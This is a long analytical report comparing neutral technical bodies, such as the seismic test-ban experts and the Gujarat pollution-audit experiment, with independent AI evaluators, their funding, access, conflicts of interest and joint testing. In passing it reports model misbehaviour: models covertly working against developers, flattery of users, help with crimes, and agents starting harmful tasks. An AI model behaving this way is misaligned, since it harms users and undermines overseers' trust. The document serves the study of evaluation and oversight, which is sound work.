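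Afterwards the argument moved to other questions. According to Lepeule (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, Moolgavkar was still questioning the statistical models in 2005 and 2007, although he had helped oversee the reanalysis. He doubted that they controlled properly for other risk factors and pointed out that they included few observations at pollution levels as low as the legal limits. Supporters of the limits gained more evidence in 2009, when the institute published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society data. According to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), the analysis again confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much higher than people had thought.

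Some opponents of the limits continued to object. In *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, a paper from a free-market think tank, Arnett (2010) says that the limits cost at least $70 billion a year and have not improved public health. Arnett repeats the original figures of 26% and 17% but calls the association weak, which is a different objection from saying that Harvard had miscalculated. This objection also leaves out how many people breathe the air. In a city where 1,000 of every 100,000 people would otherwise die in a year, a 26% increase means 260 more deaths per 100,000 people.

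The reanalysis largely resolved whether the original researchers had made serious errors, and it narrowed the dispute over whether their result depended on their choice of methods. It did not settle what caused the deaths or whether the limits were worth their cost. It also didn't satisfy people who wanted the data to be public, since only the approved team and its reviewers could see it.

A successful audit may leave a critic unconvinced. Suppose he sees a 30% chance that the data or calculations are badly wrong and, independently, a 40% chance that something other than particles explains the deaths. He therefore gives the studies' conclusion a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of being right. If an audit he fully trusts finds no serious errors, it removes the first doubt and raises his estimate to 60%. That is a considerable change, but he can still oppose the limits in good faith.

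### The Group of Scientific Experts

The United States and the Soviet Union also argued about measurements when they discussed ending nuclear tests, since each feared that the other would cheat. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that blasts in the air or sea would be easy to detect. Underground blasts were harder because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph, an instrument that records vibrations in the ground. The experts discussed a network of 160 to 180 monitoring posts. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that, even with such a network, the Americans thought about 100 suspicious events a year would need inspection, while the Soviets thought 20 would. The lower figure suited Moscow, which did not want foreign inspectors.

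A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1976, at Sweden's proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect and identify seismic events together. The conference did not ask the Group whether to ban tests or whether anyone had cheated. A Swede chaired the Group, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its secretary throughout its 20 years. Both superpowers had sent experts by 1977. A later United Nations document lists contributions from 32 countries, including India, Pakistan, Iran and China.

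The Group's first report, in 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would send standard measurements to shared data centres. Any country could ask for the full recording of an event that worried it. The members then tested and improved this design in three worldwide trials, which Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe:

| Trial | Participants | What stations sent | Data centres |
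|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic readings | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (US) |
| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Readings and recordings of selected events | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra, Arlington |
| 1995–2000 | 133 stations and 60 countries by the end | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | Arlington |

In 1991 the four centres took turns merging everyone's results into one list of events. After the trial, the Group concluded that a single centre would work better. The United States hosted the single centre and paid most of its costs, which came to about $30 million a year. Scientists from other countries worked there too, and governments could check the data it sent out, so it looked less like an American instrument than it might have.

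The trials also depended on politics. The Soviet Union insisted on small steps until 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, when its ambassador proposed exchanging full recordings. Soviet experts then began attending workshops outside Geneva. The earlier technical work gave them a project to join, but it did not cause their government to change its position.

A related dispute over the size of Soviet tests was settled more completely. A 1974 agreement limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans believed the Soviets were breaking it. They estimated the size of a blast from its P-waves, the fastest seismic waves. But the young, active rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs much of a blast's energy, while the old, stable rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so Soviet blasts looked larger than they were. In 1986 an American seismologist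 suggested that a slower type of wave, called Lg, would be more reliable. Scientists at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory, then found that, at one part of the Soviet site, P-waves exaggerated the size of blasts but Lg waves did not.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other place instruments at its test site and measure a nuclear blast. The two blasts were of similar size, but at one Norwegian station the American blast's P-waves registered as magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet blast's as 6.9. That difference means the Soviet P-waves were about 63 times as large, which made the Soviet blast look much stronger. Its Lg-waves indicated that it was within the legal limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that no sign of the controversy remained afterwards. They helped develop the method and so have an interest in its success, but the two governments' on-site measurements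 let each side check the results without relying on Norwegian seismologists.

The observatory's recordings also eased the worry that a country might hide a blast behind an earthquake. In 1979, a Soviet test of less than one kiloton took place about a minute after a large earthquake in Kamchatka. The blast stands out clearly when analysts filter out the recording's lower frequencies. One example cannot show that every attempt to hide a test would fail, but it made hiding one behind an earthquake look much riskier.

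In 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, by 158 votes to 3. Its negotiators based much of the seismic network and the data centre on the Group's design. According to NORSAR, the network has about 300 stations, including other kinds of sensor, and the treaty has 187 signatories. The network has detected all six North Korean tests. The data centre supplies recordings and lists of unusual events, but governments decide whether anyone has broken the treaty.

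The Group thus ended much of the argument about whether the world could monitor a ban, but many governments still disagreed about whether to have one. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and eight of them still had not in late 2021. Brazil and Norway have since proposed a similar group on how to verify nuclear disarmament. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, their diplomats stress that such work is neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it.

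### What the successes share

Both bodies worked on narrow questions: Krewski's team checked two studies, and the Group designed a way to detect explosions. They left to others the policy decisions about how clean the air should be and who should stop testing. Neither had to be the final authority even on the facts, because other people could compare its results with their own.

Access to raw data probably mattered more than equal funding. The Health Effects Institute had both. The Group had only shared data, because the United States paid far more than its share of the last trial and had also paid for the main Norwegian observatory. Rivals of the United States could accept this because they ran their own stations and could analyse the shared recordings themselves. When only the auditor sees the data, others cannot check the analysis this way, so it matters much more who pays the auditor.

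Both also chose most of their methods before they saw the results, and included people who were likely to object. A critic who helped choose the method can't easily call it rigged later, though he can still criticize it, as Moolgavkar did.

The power-line trial had a fairly narrow question too, and the two sides could have agreed on a list of claims. It failed because one side saw no benefit in continuing. Harvard, by contrast, was under pressure to release confidential records, and a reanalysis let it answer its critics without doing so. The critics got an independent check of data they had been unable to see. Similarly, each superpower wanted to watch the other's tests. An AI evaluator would also need to offer something to people alarmed about AI, to sceptics, and to the companies whose models it wants to examine.

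Time may be the hardest condition to copy. The reanalysis took three years from Harvard's request to the report, and the Group worked for 20 years. Rock under a test site hardly changes over such periods, but an AI company may replace its best model within months. Evaluators could agree on methods and data formats in advance and reuse them for each new model, as governments that test AI systems together are trying to do. They would still have to revise the tests as models improve, and each revision could reopen the argument about what a result means.

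Two successes also cannot show how often neutral bodies succeed, or which of their features caused the success. People remember these two because they achieved something. Suppose that 90% of all such bodies, including the failures, had access to raw data. Two picked at random would then both have it 81% of the time, so finding it in two successes would be weak evidence that it helped. A better study would list every neutral body asked to settle a technical dispute in a given period, including those that one side boycotted, and record how each was set up before looking at how its dispute turned out.

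## What makes an AI evaluator independent

Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests that evaluators run inside AI companies, because the companies keep unreleased models, training records and incident reports private. A sceptical senator cannot rerun METR's experiments at Anthropic the way the Soviet Union could check American seismic data against its own stations. He has to judge how free METR was to choose what it examined and to publish what it found. That depends on who pays an evaluator, who gives it access, who chose it, who controls what it publishes, and where its staff worked before and go next.

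### Four kinds of evaluator

| | Nonprofit | Government institute | Commercial firm | Academic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, though companies often supply free computing | Taxpayers | Clients and investors, sometimes including AI companies | Public grants, foundations, sometimes company fellowships |
| Who grants access | The company | The company, unless a law compels it | The company | Nobody for public products, the company for anything else |
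| Who chooses the evaluator | Usually the company | The government | Usually the company | The researchers themselves, for public products |
| Who controls publication | The evaluator, within limits the company negotiates | The government, within its agreements | Depends on the contract | The researchers, for public products |
| Where staff come from and go | AI companies, charities, other nonprofits | Research, industry, consultancies | Consulting and AI research | Universities, sometimes nonprofits as well |

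AI companies control most of the access, even where they pay nothing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its use of unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

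Public funding does not guarantee an evaluator access to a model either. The American government's institute relied on a voluntary agreement with Anthropic to test a Claude model in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft European Union rules that would let the European Commission demand a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and every level of access the company gives its own employees.

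Accenture, a consulting firm, is the largest commercial example. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools, including Claude, to businesses, which gives it an obvious reason not to damage Claude's reputation. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

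Academic groups can test public products without permission, but they see only what any customer sees. Their money comes from many sources. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of the field with ties to Stanford, acknowledges support from American public agencies, several foundations and, for one author, a Microsoft fellowship. People also belong to more than one kind of organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, listed Jacob Steinhardt at its launch as a Berkeley professor and the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit.

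### The AEF-1 standard

The forum published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its eight founding members included METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and a Princeton group, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what a credible evaluation needs under AEF-1:

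- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to explore, revise and repeat tests
- enough time to be thorough
- freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

The company must also have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators have to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. They record these disclosures in a checklist that they can publish with their results.

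Adopting the AEF-1 standard is voluntary, and an evaluator who cannot meet a condition can still proceed and disclose that. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but received four. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its evaluation and disclosed the shortfall, so NPR could report it.

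Four days may be enough to find a common failure but not a rare one. If SecureBio could run 150 independent trials a day, it could run 600 in four days, and seeing no failures would rule out a failure rate above about 0.5% with 95% confidence. Twenty days would allow 3,000 trials, which without a failure would rule out a rate above about 0.1%. The lost time probably hurts more than this calculation shows, because people also need time to design tests and read the results, and extra computers help less with that.

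Adan and colleagues add that an evaluator should be able to sustain its work over time, including across new releases, without the developer's permission, a requirement that a checklist for one evaluation cannot capture. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a technology company as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. By that measure, an evaluator with full access today may still lack independence if it has to worry about whether the developer will invite it back.

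### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. They also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The two companies' later actions differed considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance.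 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without the company's approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its power over Anthropic, because banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and no law requires Anthropic to renew the invitation.

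OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a different task and different terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run.
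- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's terms are the best documented, because it published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will also publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's answers.

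Transluce writes that this is not the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

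Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some such rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken. But OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders, so the engineer might say nothing to Apollo.

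### Why the right to choose matters

A company that chooses its evaluators could mislead the public without influencing any of them. Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 90% chance of judging correctly whether a model is dangerous, and the company publishes only a report it likes. If the model is dangerous, there is a 27% chance that at least one evaluator clears it. If it is safe, at least one will almost certainly clear it. The likelihood ratio of danger to safety for the published all-clear is therefore about 0.27, compared with 0.11 for a single evaluator. A reader who initially put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it to about 6%, instead of the 3% justified with a single evaluator. With ten evaluators, the reader should lower it only to 14%.

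Withholding reports works only if nobody knows about them. When a company announces an evaluation before it starts and no report appears, the missing report is a warning. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but Anthropic has named SecureBio and the chapter it is reviewing, so people would notice if nothing came out. A public register of every evaluation, with its start date and question, would give readers this protection every time. It would cost little and require no extra experts.

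OpenAI's rule about internal models leaves a similar gap. If the company kept a model internal because it behaved badly, Transluce could not publish its results on that model. Even if every published result were accurate, the public record would then cover mostly the better-behaved models.

Delaying publication can also hide bad findings for a while. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Computer security researchers commonly accept such delays because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay needs a fixed end, or a company could release its next model before anyone reads about the problems in the last one.

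### Shared funders and revolving doors

In a two-part critique published in November and December 2026, Bak-Coleman argues that none of this makes the evaluators independent. The first part describes a pattern among the forum's twelve members in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. He also applies METR's own test to the whole field, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

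Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) looks for gaps in AEF-1's conflict rules. The employment question covers only people who work for the company being evaluated or a competitor during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer. An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic but could still correctly answer "No" to this question. That assessment had moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not show this past employment.

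Another gap in AEF-1 concerns evaluators with ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

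The usual reply is that few people can do this work and most of them have had ties to the companies. Andrew Freedman, whose group campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a consultant who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have such ties. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, even though it has the money to pay them.

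The scarcity of experts is a good argument against banning everyone with a tie, but not against requiring disclosure, which removes nobody from the pool. Most of Bak-Coleman's proposals concern disclosure. One scientific journal he cites requires authors to report competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could adopt that rule immediately. He also cites American heart specialists' guidelines, which let experts with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation. Similarly, an evaluator could let a former OpenAI engineer build the tests and have someone else write the conclusions.

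Defenders of the evaluators also point out that the evaluators disclose their ties, which is partly true. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions was METR's own list of disclosures, so METR had told readers more than the checklist required. But a busy legislator is more likely to look at the "No" on the checklist than to read the notes.

He shows that evaluators have many ties to the industry, but he offers much less evidence on whether those ties change results. It is also not always clear which result a tie would favour. An evaluator who wanted a job at Anthropic might have hesitated to report that AI was greatly speeding up the company's research, because the finding alarmed people. The same evaluator might instead have been glad to report it, because a company preparing to sell shares could welcome evidence of fast progress.

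METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have wanted. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim that one catastrophic risk was very low. METR released both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned changes, and advised people to read the original. By Calvert's reasoning about surprising advice, this is good evidence that depending on Anthropic for access had not stopped METR from criticizing it.

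### Political and ideological neutrality

The same review is not evidence that METR is neutral between people who fear AI and people who don't. A finding that a company has understated a catastrophic risk is unwelcome to the company but would suit a donor who worries about catastrophe. An evaluator would have to publish reassuring results to show independence from those donors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that focuses on the danger of losing control of AI, gave a small example when he told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not misbehave in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

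Bak-Coleman's two complaints about funding therefore imply opposite biases. Influence from investors in AI companies would likely make evaluators' results too reassuring, while influence from people who expect AI to destroy humanity would likely make them too alarming. These biases may not cancel out, because one may be stronger or they may affect different parts of the work.

Ideology probably has its greatest effect on the choice of what to test. Open Philanthropy paid for tests of abilities relevant to global catastrophes, and the British and American government institutes used several of them on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A donor's concerns thus helped determine which tests were available, even though the institutes were taxpayer-funded and had no financial stake in the companies, and the scores may have been accurate. An AI ethics researcher would object that nobody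 had funded comparable tests for biased hiring software, and an audit of the institutes' accounts would not address that objection.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules cannot fix this, because a belief is not a financial interest, and an evaluator can hardly exclude everyone with an opinion about AI. Excluding only people with strong opinions would remove many of the people who have studied AI longest. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* describes a different approach, which is to recruit well-known experts who can understand other political perspectives and to publish their names. The company argues that such people have reputations to protect. That may deter obvious dishonesty, but experts known for being alarmed or unimpressed by AI may also avoid changing their views to protect their reputations.

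Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that legislators decide which risks need independent checks and that evaluators only apply the criteria. The choice of risks would still be political, but elected officials would make it openly. Kalkar and colleagues want the checks to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes, which is also a position in the dispute. Some of them work for organisations that could do the extra evaluations. Their paper lists political and ideological conflicts among the problems that need further research.

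Another way to deal with bias in the choice of tests would be a rule that lets each camp nominate some of them. The overseers of the Six Cities reanalysis included published critics of the evidence, and an AI evaluator could include such critics on its board.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required these plants to have yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

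The researchers left about half of the plants under that system. For the rest they made three changes at the start:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of proper measurements.
3. They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements.

In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

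Audits under the old system were largely unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were inventing them. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants improved.

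Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This counts against relying on an evaluator's good character. It also offers some reassurance to critics of AI evaluators, since people with ties to an industry can report honestly if the arrangement rewards them for it.

### Which parts could work for AI

The researchers introduced the three main changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only the cheapest change might not get the same results.

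A central pool would be fairly easy to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single company could then stop paying an evaluator who had criticised it, but the companies could still do so together unless someone else ran the fund. The larger problem is that METR and Transluce already take no fees from the companies they assess. They depend on those companies for access, which a pool of money would not change. A legal right of access, like the one in the EU's draft rules, would be a closer equivalent to the Gujarat pool.

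Random assignment is harder. It needs interchangeable auditors, and the few groups that can test models for biological weapons risks cannot replace specialists in models' internal workings. Companies will also want to vet anyone who sees their secrets. But a public body could still choose the evaluator instead of the company, as the Health Effects Institute did for Harvard. Where two or three evaluators are qualified to assess the same kind of risk, the public body could choose one at random.

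The shortage may also be less severe than it sounds. If five developers each need an audit every six months, and each audit takes six people four months, as Apollo's will, the work comes to 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time people. Covering four kinds of risk separately would take about 80. Finding 80 people with the right skills and no conflicts of interest would be difficult, but not impossible for an industry this rich.

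Spot checks look the most promising, since a second team would repeat only a small share of the work. They might even be more precise than in Gujarat, because a company can store the exact version of a model that the first team tested, while a factory's smoke varies from day to day. Spot checks deter false reports if the chance of a check multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the evaluator gains from misreporting. If a flattering report brings in $200,000 of future work and exposure costs the evaluator $5 million, checking just over 4% of reports would be enough, provided the check always detects the problem.

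That proviso is important. Gujarat's auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit, and anyone with the right equipment could repeat the measurement. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could verify or refute. A second team can recount how often a model broke into a test network, but it cannot measure whether a safety argument is convincing. There is also no public evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors did. The more likely problems are a narrow scope, a missing section or mild wording, which spot checks are bad at finding.

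### Designs for a permanent system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal, proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including their security and decision-making, instead of single models. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before joining a company they might audit, and company staff would have to wait before becoming auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accountants of listed American companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Spot checks depend on that penalty, and nobody could impose it without such a body.

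Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they justify. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would presumably do some of the auditing. These co-authors know the practical obstacles first-hand, and they would benefit if governments made audits compulsory.

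Kalkar and colleagues describe laws that would create independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. They want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested. They would also separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate, which was the principle behind Gujarat's central pool.

American states have begun to pass such laws. In September 2026 California created a licence for verification organisations but did not require anyone to hire one. Connecticut will test up to five of these organisations. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Elsewhere, self-assessment is still the norm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance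 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 relevant legal provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party.

A licence would keep out unqualified evaluators, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing the most agreeable qualified one. The plants in Gujarat had also been choosing among state-approved auditors.

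## Joint tests and shared benchmarks

Gujarat's auditors became more honest partly because another team might repeat their measurements. AI evaluators can use the same check by separately running agreed tests on the same system and comparing the results. Governments have run such joint tests since autumn 2024 through a network of institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

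### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
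| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and transcripts to find out why the mathematics scores differed. Their programs extracted the model's final answers in different ways and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose by six points. Singapore had originally recorded almost three times as many mistakes as the American institute, and most of the extra mistakes came from the testers' software.

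The reading scores differed because the teams chose different instructions for the model, not because anyone made an error. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the British one is closer to what a casual user would get. An evaluator who wanted a model to look harmless could therefore stop refining the instructions early, without falsifying anything. Publishing scores for several sets of instructions would make this harder to hide.

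### Judging behaviour

A mathematics problem has a right answer, but people can disagree about whether a model behaved safely. Such disagreement came up repeatedly in the network's two exercises in 2025.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models' safeguards in ten languages. People and an AI judge both graded the answers, and they disagreed on 18.9% of those in Japanese. Across languages, they disagreed most often because a model had given a warning followed by the harmful advice, and the AI judge had accepted the warning. The Canadian institute pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired.

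*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next exercise, which tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and computer security. On fraud and leaks, two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send a doctor someone's personal data without removing the name.

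An agent can look safe in such tests because it is incompetent. The agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it, whereas they finished it in English. The Canadian graders concluded that the agents were worse at using their tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Faulty tests can also make an agent look less capable. The instructions for one security task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

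### Two pipelines, mostly the same answer

In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published the closest test yet of whether separate teams get the same result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 office and personal tasks, such as handling a refund or summarising a meeting, in which they could accidentally reveal private information. Each country's institute wrote six tasks and ran all 12 on software it had built itself. The table shows how often each agent did everything correctly and safely.

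| Tasks written by | Agent | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most of the results from the two institutes' software match rather well. Five of the six pairs are within five points, and the agents finish in the same order on both institutes' software for each set of tasks. With about 60 runs behind each figure, chance alone could produce gaps of up to about 15 points. Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce scores, which is true of agent B on Singapore's tasks, where the two results are 23 points apart.

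Agreement between teams shows that a result can be repeated, but the teams may share an error. Singapore and Korea used different software but the same tasks and the same AI judge, so a consistent mistake by that judge would appear in both sets of results. Similarly, if ten laboratories had copied the security task with the wrong file name, they could all have underestimated the agents.

Agreement on results also does not show that a test measures the danger in dispute. In 2024, the three institutes' scores on school mathematics were within two points of one another, but nobody's view of AI risk depended on those scores. An agent that reveals a supplier's prices to a customer has failed at something businesses care about, but that failure provides little evidence about whether AI could escape human control. A safetyist and an accelerationist could both accept every figure in the table without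 changing their views.

The institutes also hide which models got which scores, which limits their reports' use as evidence. The anonymity probably makes cooperation easier, since their stated aim is to improve methods. But a senator cannot use the joint tests to find out whether a particular company's agent leaks data.

### What the network did next

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed its mandate and its name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping the word "safety" may make the network easier for sceptics to accept.

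The network completed its first guidance on best practice at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how third-party evaluators should choose benchmarks, bring out a model's best performance, keep logs and make results comparable. The three institutes had differed on these subjects in 2024. France's institute separately advised evaluators with little time to ask first which decision a result would inform, and which results would change that decision. The network plans to work on agents next.

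### Two rivals exchange models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings on the same day in August. Each company used its own tests and neither repeated the other's, so this was not joint testing in the strict sense. Each relaxed some external safety filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, had a Claude-based agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models and used Claude to score the conversations. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with crimes. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter its users.

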